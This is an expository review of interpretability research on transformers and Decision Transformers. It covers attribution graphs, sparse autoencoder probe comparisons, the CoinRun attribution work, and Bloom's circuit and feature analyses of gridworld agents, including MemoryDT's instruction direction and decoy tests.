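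The graph led from the final digits of "1711" to the prediction, as expected, and several of its most influential units responded to large numbers in ordinary text. But when Goodfire varied the starting year, two of these units raised roughly the same late years each time. One raised "62" even when the war had begun in 1790. Another unit was active only for starting years from 06 to 14. The transcoders therefore divided the comparison differently from the neurons, with some parts specific to a narrow range of years. Goodfire chose the units from a single sentence, so others might explain the comparison for other years.

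### Adding attention to the graphs

Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so, as Hanna and colleagues acknowledge, they often miss features that matter only because they direct a head's attention. In the induction circuit, for example, a graph could show the induction head copying B without showing that the previous-token head had marked B's position.

Restoring the QK side requires a description of the whole stream, because queries and keys are computed from everything in it, including the outputs of other heads. Transcoders describe only what MLPs write. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream in their 2025 work on explaining attention through pairs of features. If position $i$ contains features with directions $d_a$ and activations $f_a(i)$, then the score before the softmax is approximately

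$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_b$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In a Decision Transformer, $a$ might be "at a junction" in the state token and $b$ might be "high target" in the RTG token. If their activations are 2 and 1.5 and the last factor is 0.8, this pair adds 2.4 to the score.

With 50 active features at each position, the sum has 2,500 terms for each head and pair of positions. A large term doesn't guarantee attention, since the softmax depends on how the score compares with those of other positions. If the same feature pair adds 2.4 to the score of every RTG token in the context, it moves attention towards RTG tokens in general but doesn't explain why the head attends to one of them more than the others. To explain that, a researcher would have to compare the scores of two positions and look for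 the feature pairs that account for the difference.

### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

Several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes on the model's activations detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder units generalised noticeably worse to those prompts. The team published these results as *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* and made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

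*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) looked for conditions that might favour the method. It compared probes on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Autoencoder probes performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

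These results are serious evidence against the idea that autoencoder units are the model's true features, because a probe built on the true features should generalise well. But they concern properties that researchers could already name and label, so they provide less evidence about whether autoencoders can discover unexpected features, such as the one for base64 text that encodes plain English. Anthropic has continued to develop the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

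A gridworld is well suited to probes because the researcher can list every object, position and target, generate as many labelled examples as needed, and check a direction by changing it and seeing whether the action changes. Othello-GPT was equally well suited to probes, but the first linear ones failed because their labels didn't match how the model encoded the board.

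## The first circuit analysis of a Decision Transformer (February 2023)

In February 2023, Bloom used attribution, ablation and the QK and OV circuits to analyze a one-layer Decision Transformer that steers an agent across a small room with moving obstacles. One of the works he named as background, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), had done a similar analysis of a network that played a video game from images. Bloom took from it a way to attribute decisions, the idea of an interactive interface, and a hypothesis about when a network's features are interpretable.

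### Attribution in a game-playing image network

Hilton and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent must dodge enemies, buzzsaws and lava to collect a coin at the end. The network receives a single 64 by 64 pixel image and outputs probabilities for nine actions, along with a value that estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for the time that takes. After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

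To find out which objects raised or lowered the value, Hilton and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. A simpler method multiplies each activation in a hidden layer by the gradient of the value with respect to it, but this can count the same effect twice. Suppose the value is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. The gradients are 3 and 2, so each activation gets an attribution of 6. The total is 12, although the value is only 6. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations:

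$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations and $F$ computes the value from them. In the example, the average gradients are 1.5 and 1, each activation gets an attribution of 3, and the total is 6. In general, the attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. If $F$ is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere, so multiplying it once by each activation gives the exact attributions. Direct logit attribution is this linear case, and Bloom describes his method as a single-step version of integrated gradients.

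Hilton and colleagues then grouped the layer's channels into a few combinations and looked at the image patches that activated each one most strongly. Many combinations responded to one kind of object, such as coins or buzzsaws. The attributions also explained some errors. In one case, the value rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

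*Understanding RL Vision* tested this interpretation by editing the weights so that the next layer ignored the buzzsaw direction. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the network used the direction to avoid buzzsaws. However, when Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed because of them in 32.20 per cent of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them.

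### The diversity hypothesis

Interpretable features were much easier to find in the convolutional layer that located objects than in the other four. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects but hardly varies its visual patterns and rules. Hilton and colleagues proposed that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at that level. They reasoned that a network can memorise uniform data but needs general features to cope with varied data.

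They tested this by training networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two networks for each size of set. Two researchers judged whether each network's features responded consistently to the same objects and whether their effects on the value made sense. Averaged over both networks and both researchers, the results were:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
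|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgments were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. They could also partly guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues still considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

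### The task and its recordings

Bloom did this analysis as his final project for ARENA, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. Decision Transformers interested him because one model can act like agents of different quality, depending on the RTG. Changing the RTG and watching what else changes could also help locate circuits.

He chose Dynamic Obstacles, one of the tasks in the MiniGrid collection of gridworlds. The agent must reach a green goal square in the corner of an otherwise empty room while obstacles move at random. It can go forward, turn left or turn right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page, reaching the goal after $n$ steps, with a limit of $N$, earns

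$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{n}{N}$$

An agent that runs out of time gets 0, and one that hits an obstacle gets −1. Bloom adds that walking into a wall also gives −1, and that either collision ends the episode. By this formula, a reward of 0.9 means the agent reached the goal in one-ninth of the allowed steps, and 0.3 means it took seven-ninths. The only reward comes at the end, so the RTG is the same at every step of an episode.

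The recordings came from an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Bloom saved the agent's episodes while it was learning, so they include failures as well as successes. He would have preferred to collect episodes from separate agents of known quality, but this method was quicker. A commenter recommended using separate agents because the researcher then knows which policies are in the data. In a simple game, the commenter had trained a similar model on a mixture of a good agent's actions and random ones. With an RTG of 1, the model reproduced the good agent's actions, and with an RTG of 0, it gave all actions equal probability.

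### A model built for analysis

Bloom trained Decision Transformers with up to two layers, two or four heads, vectors of 32 to 128 dimensions and one, three or nine time steps of context. The model that performed well most reliably had one layer, two heads, 128 dimensions and a single time step, so its context contained only the RTG and the current state. An example command in the project's documentation for a model of the same size gives the MLP 256 neurons.

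Bloom also simplified the architecture. The original Decision Transformer passes its RTG, state and action embeddings through tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. He removed the tanh, so each embedding is a linear function of its input. He also removed layer normalisation, so direct logit attribution is exact and has no error from freezing the scale. Each attention head still has a softmax, so the model as a whole is not linear.

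The analysis relied on TransformerLens, a software library for examining transformers. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic because, as he explains in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the available tools were good for running models but not for studying their internals. The library can save every activation from a run, and each activation has a "hook point" where researchers can insert a function to change it before the run continues. Ablating an attention head this way takes a few lines of code. In the notebook's example, setting one first-layer head's values to zero in GPT-2 Small raises the loss on a sentence from 4.0 to 5.5.

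Bloom later became the maintainer of TransformerLens. Earlier versions of the library rebuilt each model architecture in its own code, which was slow and could introduce errors. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a replacement that adds hook points to a model's existing code and supports 48 architectures. The older interface still works, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

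Bloom also built an app that lets a researcher play the game while watching the model's activations and preferences at every step. He took the idea from the interface in *Understanding RL Vision*.

### Preference directions

The model's final stream at the state token is a sum of four vectors: the state embedding $s$ (including the time embedding), the outputs of the two heads, $h_0$ and $h_1$, and the output of the MLP, $m$. Let $w_F$ and $w_R$ be the unembedding vectors for "forward" and "right". The difference between the two logits is then

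$$(w_F - w_R)\cdot s + (w_F - w_R)\cdot h_0 + (w_F - w_R)\cdot h_1 + (w_F - w_R)\cdot m$$

Bloom calls $w_F - w_R$ a preference direction. A component pushes the model towards going forward rather than turning right if its dot product with this direction is positive, and the reverse if it is negative. The RTG has no term of its own because it acts only through the heads.

A single preference direction can't fully describe a choice among three actions. If the logits are 2 for "forward", 0.5 for "left" and 0 for "right", the model goes forward about 74 per cent of the time. If some component then adds 3 to the logit for "left", the model turns left about 80 per cent of the time, even though the difference between "forward" and "right" is still 2. Bloom found that the logits for "left" and "right" were strongly correlated in this model, so the forward/right direction captures most of the choice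 between moving and turning, but it can't explain why the agent turns one way rather than the other.

### Does the agent get the reward it is asked for?

Bloom tested whether the model produces agents of different quality by running it with a range of RTGs and plotting the average reward against the RTG. The curve was S-shaped, whereas perfect calibration would give a straight line. The average reward was close to the RTG at −1, 0 and near 1, but often far from it in between.

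Bloom gave reasons not to worry about the rest of the curve. The training data contain no RTGs between −1 and 0. Low positive RTGs are rare, and to hit one the agent must reach the goal after a particular number of steps while obstacles randomly get in its way. A commenter objected that random delays should average out, so the model could still be right on average. Bloom agreed that this might hold with unlimited data, but he thought a model would lose little by finishing at the wrong time, compared with failing when it should succeed, and so might devote little capacity to timing. When he asked the agent for an RTG of 0.3, its return was closer to 0.8, which is much more common in the data.

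*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) also found poor calibration in a standard Decision Transformer that controlled a simulated four-legged robot. For every target tested, the RTG fell well below zero by the end of the episode, so the robot collected much more reward than requested. The model attended mostly to state tokens and little to RTG tokens. The paper takes this as a sign that the model absorbs little information about the target, although the effect of attending to a token also depends on what the OV circuit writes.

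### Behaviour at three targets

For the circuit analysis, Bloom concentrated on the three well-calibrated regions. He used an RTG of 0.9 for success, since the time penalty makes 1 impossible. The model avoided these squares:

| Square ahead | RTG −1 | RTG 0 | RTG 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Obstacle | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Goal | Avoided | Avoided | Entered |

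An agent with an RTG of 0 has to survive without reaching the goal, so it must avoid everything. An agent with an RTG of −1 could achieve that return by walking into a wall, but apparently it doesn't.

The table limits where each behaviour can come from. The state embedding is the same whatever the RTG, so it can produce only behaviour that the RTG doesn't change, such as wall avoidance. The responses to obstacles and goals depend on the RTG, so they must involve a head. The MLP can also contribute, because it reads the heads' outputs.

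### The square ahead as two numbers

MiniGrid gives the agent a view of 7 by 7 squares. Three numbers describe each square's kind of object, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The third is irrelevant in a room without doors. Bloom flattened these 147 numbers into a list and multiplied them by a matrix to get the state embedding. Each number therefore adds a fixed vector, scaled by its value, to the embedding. The dot product of that vector with the forward/right direction gives the number's weight in the decision.

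For the square directly ahead, the object number has a weight of 0.27 and the colour number has a weight of −0.742. The square's contribution to "forward" minus "right" is

$$0.27 \times \text{object} - 0.742 \times \text{colour}$$

which gives:

| Square ahead | Object | Colour | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 − 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.54 − 3.71 | −3.17 |
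| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 1.62 − 1.484 | 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 2.16 − 0.742 | 1.42 |

The state embedding is mainly a wall detector. If nothing else changes, replacing an empty square with a wall makes "forward" about 31 times less probable relative to "right". Replacing it with the goal makes "forward" about three times more probable, while an obstacle makes only about a 13 per cent difference.

These contributions look odd because MiniGrid's numbers are labels, but the matrix treats them as amounts. An obstacle is object 6 and the goal is object 8, so the object channel contributes a third more for the goal than for an obstacle. If the model learns a negative weight to avoid obstacles, it will avoid the goal even more strongly. Early versions of Bloom's model did avoid the goal. He fixed this by training more often on the last step of each episode, where the agent either reaches the goal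 or doesn't. The colour channel helps separate obstacles from the goal, but it also makes the model respond far more strongly to walls than to obstacles, because walls are colour 5 and obstacles are colour 2.

One-hot coding would avoid the problem. It replaces each label with a list of zeros and a single 1, so every kind of object has its own weight. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes a function that does this, using 20 numbers per square instead of three. Bloom had left out one-hot coding to keep the analysis simple and realised the consequences only after doing much of the work.

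Bloom concluded that the encoding directly causes the model to avoid walls much more strongly than obstacles. But the task could produce the same difference. Avoiding walls is right at every RTG, so the model can build it into the state embedding, whereas avoiding obstacles is right only at some RTGs and has to go through the heads. In a later reply to a comment, Bloom said he had seen the results replicated with a better encoding, and that they were mostly similar but a little easier to interpret. So the general split between the state embedding and the heads probably doesn't depend on the encoding, even if the particular weights do.

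The weights for the square ahead are also only part of the state embedding, and many other squares had sizeable weights that Bloom could not fully explain. Hilton and colleagues described a similar difficulty in CoinRun, where a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. A network that should raise its value estimate by 2 per cent there could add 1 per cent for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In Bloom's room, walls always adjoin other walls, and the goal never changes its corner or colour. The model can use any of these regularities to recognise where it is, so the weight of a single square may mean little on its own. Because of this lack of variety, Bloom found the diversity hypothesis a helpful way to think about the model.

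### Removing the heads and the MLP

Bloom replaced the outputs of head 0, head 1 and the MLP with their averages, one at a time, and found similar results when he set them to zero. Each removal disrupted a particular behaviour:

| Component removed | RTG | What the agent then did |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Entered the goal when coming from above |
| Head 1 | 0.9 | Walked into obstacles |
| MLP | −1 | Moved towards the goal when coming from the left |

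The model needs different components to avoid the same goal from two sides. The agent's view turns with the agent, so the wall beside the goal is on its left when it comes from above and on its right when it comes from the left. These are different inputs, and training doesn't force the model to treat them alike.

The heads mostly prevent actions. Head 0 discourages entering the goal when the RTG is −1 or 0, but it doesn't encourage entering it when the RTG is positive. Head 1 discourages walking into obstacles when the RTG is 0 or positive, but it doesn't encourage collisions at −1. The MLP amplifies both heads. Removing either head therefore eliminates its direct contribution and also reduces the MLP's contribution in the same direction.

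One commenter was surprised at how clearly the ablations separated the behaviours. Bloom had not expected this either, and saw no strong reason to expect it in larger models. He supported the results with a few example situations, whereas Hilton and colleagues had measured their edits over 10,000 levels. He also removed components one at a time, so the experiments don't show whether one component could compensate for the loss of another.

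### Obstacle avoidance through head 1

Bloom's most detailed explanation concerns head 1 at a positive RTG. The head can attend to only two tokens, the RTG and the state itself. If $p$ is its attention to the RTG, its contribution to "forward" minus "right" is

$$p\,c_{\text{RTG}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{state}}$$

where each $c$ is what the OV circuit would contribute if the head gave that token all its attention.

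The QK circuit determines $p$. Bloom plotted how each number in the agent's view affects the score for the RTG token, and found that anything other than an empty square ahead lowers it, so the head attends more to the state. Through the OV circuit, high object numbers in the square ahead lower the logit of "forward". The highest in this task are the obstacle's 6 and the goal's 8. If $c_{\text{RTG}}$ is positive, the shift of attention also reduces how much the RTG raises the logit of "forward".

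An example with invented values for the head shows how these parts could work together. Suppose $c_{\text{RTG}}$ is 1 and $c_{\text{state}}$ is −0.1 times the object number. The state embedding's contributions are the real ones from Bloom's calculation:

| Square ahead | $p$ | Head 1, from RTG | Head 1, from state | State embedding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.27 | 1.05 |
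| Obstacle | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.54 | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Goal | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.72 | 1.42 | 0.80 |

The agent would go forward into an empty square or the goal and turn away from an obstacle. The head discourages entering the goal even more than hitting an obstacle, because the goal is coded as 8 and an obstacle as 6. The agent enters the goal only because the state embedding outweighs the head. With one-hot coding, the head could respond to obstacles alone.

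The explanation is weakest on the sign of $c_{\text{RTG}}$. Bloom calculated the dot product of the RTG embedding with the forward/right direction, which was about 1.13, and inferred that attending to the RTG favours going forward. (The dot product with the right/left direction was only about −0.16.) But the head multiplies the embedding by $W_{OV}$, which could shrink or reverse the effect, and Bloom's calculation doesn't include that matrix.

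The explanation also leaves open what the head does at an RTG of −1. Apart from a bias and the time embedding, the RTG token's vector is the RTG multiplied by a fixed vector, so this part of its attention score is proportional to the RTG. If an obstacle lowers this part of the score at 0.9, it must raise it at −1. The head would then attend more to the RTG and less to the state, so the obstacle would discourage forward movement less, which fits the observed behaviour. However, if the RTG embedding favours going forward at 0.9, it opposes going forward at −1, so the extra attention to the RTG would discourage forward movement. Patching activations between the two RTGs in the same scene would show which effect is larger. Bloom listed activation patching as future work.

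Bloom had not worked out how the MLP amplifies the heads either. Callum McDougall, who ran the ARENA programme with Matt Putz, suggested comparing the directions that the MLP's neurons read with those that the OV circuit writes, and Bloom planned to do this next.

### What a one-step model can show

Bloom called the study a proof of concept and did not consider any of its evidence rigorous. He and his readers had looked for patterns in a live interface, where it is easy to miss occasional exceptions to a clear rule. He pointed out that none of his methods would have detected strange behaviour in rare situations.

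He had also chosen training settings to make the model as interpretable as possible. He kept training it long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, so that weight decay would favour a general solution over a memorised one. There was some evidence that the model performed well long before it became interpretable. A Decision Transformer trained only until it performs well may therefore be harder to analyse, even if it has the same architecture and task.

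The study showed that methods developed for language models can be applied to a Decision Transformer. Ablations linked particular behaviours to particular components, and the weights gave a plausible mechanism for one of those behaviours. Bloom regarded this as only weak evidence that more complicated models would be interpretable, because his model had one layer, three actions and no layer normalisation.

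Bloom's model also could not contain an induction head, because it receives no earlier states or actions to match. It has only one layer, so neither head can use the other's output, and the heads can compose only with the MLP.

A longer context might not have changed this. According to Bloom's documentation, the PPO agent that produced the recordings responded only to the latest time step. Its past actions could at most indicate how far its training had progressed, and obstacles that move at random can't be predicted from their earlier positions. The documentation lists tasks that require memory among the project's next steps.

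## MemoryDT and its instruction feature (May to October 2023)

In May 2023, Bloom introduced MemoryDT, a larger Decision Transformer trained on a task that requires information from earlier observations. He described its behaviour and some early patching results in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023). In October, Bloom and Bailey found a direction in MemoryDT's embeddings that represents the object the model has to remember. They used this direction to predict which misleading objects would make the model turn the wrong way.

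### The memory task

In MiniGrid's Memory task, the agent starts at one end of a corridor with an object beside it, either a key or a ball. At the far end there is a key on one side and a ball on the other. The agent earns a reward by going to the object that matches the one at the start. It gets nothing if it goes to the other object or runs out of time. Bloom and Bailey call the starting object the instruction and the other two the targets.

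Only the instruction and the arrangement of the targets change between episodes. Let $A$ be 1 if the instruction is a key, and let $B$ be 1 if the ball is the target on the left:

| Instruction | Left target | Right target | $A$ | $B$ | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Key | Ball | Key | 1 | 1 | Right |
| Ball | Key | Ball | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Ball | Ball | Key | 0 | 1 | Left |

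The agent should turn left when exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1, which is their exclusive-or, $A$ XOR $B$. Changing either one reverses the correct turn, so the model needs both. When the RTG is 0, the model is supposed to fail, which reverses the turn again.

No weighted sum of $A$ and $B$ gives the right answer in all four rows. The agent's first view contains the instruction and both targets, but the model embeds each observation as a sum of vectors. The embedding alone therefore can't determine the turn, so later layers have to combine the two facts.

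When the agent reaches the end of the corridor, it can see the targets but can no longer see the instruction, so its view is the same whether the instruction was a key or a ball. A policy that uses only the current view can do no better than chance here unless the agent turns back to look. MemoryDT can use an attention head to copy information about the instruction from an earlier state token.

### The model and its recordings

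MemoryDT has three layers, each with eight heads of 32 dimensions, and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The context holds 26 tokens from nine time steps: nine RTGs, nine states and eight actions. Unlike the obstacle-room model, MemoryDT uses layer normalisation, which Bloom would have preferred to avoid.

He also adopted one-hot coding, which the earlier model lacked, so the model learns a separate vector for each object type, each colour and each state in each of the 49 squares in view. "Key at (2,6)" and "key at (4,2)" therefore start out unrelated, and the model has to learn that both are keys.

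To make the recordings, Bloom trained a recurrent agent with PPO until it reliably solved the task, then saved 24,000 episodes. The agent chose its actions at temperature 1 in a third of them and at temperature 5 in the rest. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so an action whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable at temperature 1, but only 1.8 times as probable at temperature 5. The extra randomness produced failures and episodes in which the agent recovered from a mistake.

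MemoryDT chooses among seven actions, including "pick up", "drop" and "done". Bloom calls it an "agent simulator" because it learns to imitate both versions of the recorded agent. The RTG gives a partial clue about which version produced an episode, since the more random one fails more often. A pointless earlier action is another clue, although even the ordinary version sometimes took pointless actions because PPO gave it a small bonus for varied behaviour.

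### Behaviour and attention

Bloom explored the model by controlling the agent in his app. With an RTG of about 0.9, MemoryDT confidently walks forward four times, turns towards the matching target and goes to it. With an RTG of 0, it goes to the other target. If the user makes the agent turn the wrong way at the end of the corridor, the model still usually continues forward, so this turn is the only real decision on the route.

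In only one of the four versions of the task, where the instruction is a key and the key is on the left, the agent hesitates at the end of the corridor when the RTG is about 0.9. If it takes the most probable action each time, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, and then a third time to face the key. With an RTG of 0, the model turns right towards the ball 88 per cent of the time, so it can identify the losing turn in the same scene. Bloom had no explanation for this difference.

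Bloom also looked at one attention head in the first layer. With an RTG of 0.9, the state and action tokens attended to the state token for the agent's first view (S5), but the RTG tokens did not. Action tokens also attended to earlier actions, which he thought might help the model identify which version of the agent it was imitating.

When he set every RTG to 0, the state tokens still attended to S5, but the later RTG and action tokens now attended to R7, the RTG token two steps before the decision. All nine RTG tokens contain the same target, and a first-layer head reads only the embeddings, so the head must distinguish R7 by its time embedding. The attention pattern doesn't show what the head copies from R7, or whether this affects the turn.

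### Patching the instruction and the target

Bloom next used activation patching on the version of the task in which the model gives "left" and "right" nearly equal probability. With the key instruction, the logit of "left" minus the logit of "right" was −0.066. Changing the instruction from a key to a ball lowered the difference to −8.275, making "right" about 3,900 times as probable as "left". Patching individual activations between the two runs showed that information about the instruction moves immediately from S5 to S9.

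If a first-layer head moves the information, it does so before any MLP has processed S5, which limits where the model can compute the exclusive-or. The head would be copying the instruction rather than a finished decision to turn left or right, and the model would have to combine the instruction with the target layout at S9. Bloom did not trace this later step.

To patch the RTG, Bloom changed all nine RTG tokens together, because the model never receives conflicting targets in training. This changed the logit difference from −0.066 to −5.096. Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 1 recovered 0.87 of the gap, bringing the difference to about −0.72, but restoring the output of the next MLP recovered nothing. Bloom found this strange and wondered whether he had made a mistake.

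The two results can both be correct if Bloom restored each MLP's output separately. The MLP in layer 1 could affect the logits directly or through a head in the last layer, without going through the last MLP. Restoring the last MLP's output would then make no difference. Path patching, which he planned to use next, could test this.

The RTG labels in this experiment are also uncertain. Bloom gives an RTG of 0 for the original run and 0.9 for the changed one, but he describes the model as hesitating at 0.9 and strongly preferring "right" at 0. That description fits the two logit differences better if the labels are reversed.

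Repeated RTG tokens make this kind of analysis harder. The same target is available from any of nine tokens, so patching one might have little effect even if the model relies heavily on the target. Bloom cited this redundancy as a reason to consider other kinds of model.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, removed the RTG tokens for a different reason. Each RTG is a single number but takes up as much of the sequence as a full state, which increases the computation needed for attention. Their model, SlimDT, combines the RTG with the state representations and processes a sequence of only states and actions. It scored higher than a standard Decision Transformer on the usual robot-control datasets, for example 94.2 against 86.8 on one locomotion dataset. The best version for locomotion added the RTG after the transformer had processed the sequence, so its attention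 patterns can't depend on the RTG. This would make them simpler to analyse than MemoryDT's.

### Clusters in the embeddings

Bloom and Bailey began with the learned vectors for each object and position. All had a length of about 0.32 before training. Some grew much longer, especially those for keys and balls in positions that matter to the task. Others hardly changed because their object seldom or never appeared in that position.

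They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A key and a ball at the same position, which can't both be present, often had nearly opposite vectors. The vectors for objects that appear together were often similar. For instance, from the start of the corridor, a key at (1,2) always comes with a ball at (5,2), and their vectors were similar.

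The vectors also clustered by what an object means for the task. The agent's view moves with it, so the instruction appears at (2,6) when the agent is at the start, at (4,2) or (4,3) when it looks back, and at (0,5) or (1,5) if it turns early. Keys at several of these positions had similar vectors, although the model received them as separate inputs.

Bloom and Bailey used principal component analysis (PCA) to find what each cluster had in common. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. They applied it to the vectors for keys and balls at (2,6), (4,2), (4,3) and (0,5). The first two directions explained 85.12 per cent of the variance. The first separated keys from balls at every position, so Bloom and Bailey called it the instruction feature.

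The second was harder to interpret. It separated the starting view from the look-back view, but in opposite ways for keys and balls. A simple example shows why this might happen:

| Object | View | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Start | (2, 1) |
| Ball | Start | (−2, −1) |
| Key | Look-back | (2, −1) |
| Ball | Look-back | (−2, 1) |

The key and ball vectors in each view are exact opposites. The first number identifies the object and accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. The second identifies the view, but only once the object is known, because its sign reverses between keys and balls. Opposite vectors always produce this reversal, so the second direction need not be a separate feature. This doesn't explain why Bloom and Bailey also saw a noticeable component in the second direction for objects at (3,4), where the instruction wouldn't normally appear.

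The 85.12 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it would be for a large set of vectors. If the vectors in each of the four pairs were exact opposites, all eight would fit in four dimensions, and two of those dimensions would explain at least half of the variance whatever the vectors represented. The clean separation of keys from balls is better evidence.

For the targets, the first two directions explained 83.69 per cent of the variance. One represented the layout seen from the start of the corridor and the other the layout seen from the end. The model therefore had a common direction for the instruction when seen from different places, but mostly separate directions for the targets. Bloom and Bailey saw a faint sign of a general target feature and suspected that it might have developed with more training.

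### Decoy objects

If the model detects the instruction by adding up contributions along one direction, other objects should be able to cancel the instruction's contribution. Bloom and Bailey predicted that if the instruction was a key, adding two balls to the first observation at (0,5) and (4,2) would make the model act as if the instruction were a ball. The agent normally sees an instruction at those positions only after turning, so the training data contain no view with all three objects.

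They tested every combination of instruction, target layout and RTG, using an RTG of either 0 or 0.892, which is the highest reward an optimal agent can get. In each case the agent had walked forward four times and was about to turn. They measured the effect with the restored logit difference, where 0 means the decoys changed nothing and 1 means they had the same effect as swapping the instruction itself. With both decoys, most results were between 0.80 and 0.90, and the highest was 0.92.

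Single decoys had less consistent effects. In about half the cases, one decoy had roughly half the effect of swapping the instruction, while in some others it did almost nothing. When the instruction was a ball, the targets were "Ball-Key" and the RTG was 0, a key at (0,5) scored 0.43 but a key at (4,2) scored 0.03.

An example with invented values shows how both patterns could arise. Suppose a key instruction has a value of 1 along the feature direction, a ball instruction has −1, and each decoy ball adds −0.9:

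| First observation | Feature value | Restored if the effect is linear | Restored if only the sign matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key and one decoy | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Key and two decoys | −0.8 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Ball instead of key | −1.0 | 1 | 1 |

Bloom and Bailey found that two decoys changed the feature less than swapping the instruction did, which may be why they restored less than 1. When they plotted the logit difference against the feature value, the relationship looked nearly linear in some scenes and S-shaped in others, so the model may not always use the feature in the same way.

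### Changing the feature directly

A decoy adds a whole embedding vector, which could affect the model in other ways. Bloom and Bailey therefore changed only the component of the first observation along the instruction direction. The logit difference responded much as it had to the decoys. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to choose a turn.

They concluded that the feature entirely explains the decoys' effect. A more direct test would be to add the decoys while holding the feature at its original value, and check that the turn didn't change. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, in which a patch activates an unused pathway, is less concerning here because swapping the real instruction also changes the feature.

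The decoys also worked on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant with a different kind of MLP. Two decoys came closer to the full effect of swapping the instruction, and sometimes exceeded it. The two positions in the "Ball-Key" case again had unequal effects. Both models learned from the same recordings and have similar architectures, so this is only weak evidence for universality, but it shows that the feature is not an accident of one training run.

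MemoryDT doesn't always compute the exclusive-or. Reversing the sign of the instruction feature usually reverses the preferred turn, but not when the targets are "Key-Ball" and the RTG is 0.892. This appears to be the layout in which Bloom had seen the model look back. With a ball as the instruction, the agent should turn right. With a key it should turn left, but turning right three times also leaves it facing the key. Turning right can therefore lead to success with either instruction, so reversing the first turn is less necessary. In Bloom's patching results from May, changing the instruction made the preference for "right" much stronger but did not reverse it, which fits this explanation if the original run used the high RTG.

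Bloom and Bailey left the circuit to future work. They planned to find out how the model uses its features to predict actions, why its preference sometimes fails to reverse, and how the RTG affects the circuits. They also mentioned unpublished results suggesting that the model detects separate ranges of RTG. In a reply to a comment, they said their investigation treated the circuits as a black box. Their experiments show what information the model uses from its first observation and how changing that information affects the turn, but not which heads and neurons carry out the steps in between.

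### What an induction head would do with a trajectory

Neither post reports an induction head in MemoryDT, so the following is an inference from how induction heads work. In a Decision Transformer, each state token is followed by the action taken in that state, so an induction head would copy the action that followed an earlier matching state.

Suppose the agent turns left at a junction $J$, moves forward in a corridor $C$ and later returns to the junction:

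$$(1, J, \text{left},\; 1, C, \text{forward},\; 1, J)$$

A first-layer head at the token "left" could attend to $J$ and record that this action came after $J$. The two tokens share a time embedding, so the head only has to find the state token from the same step. At the final $J$, a head in a later layer could use the current state as its query, match it to the record at "left" and copy that action to the output. Its OV circuit would have to map each action's embedding to a higher logit for that action.

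Matching would be less exact than in text. A state embedding is a sum of many facts about the scene, so two views that differ in one object may still match well. This would help when the difference doesn't matter, but in the memory task a small difference can reverse the correct action. The head could also match on the RTG, but a constant RTG wouldn't help it choose between earlier visits.

Copying would help little on MemoryDT's normal route because the agent's view changes with every step. States can repeat in the more random recordings, for example when the agent turns left and then right again, but a random action on the first visit is little help in predicting the action on the second. At the decision, the model needs to look up the first observation, which contains the instruction, whereas induction would look up an earlier view that matches the current one.

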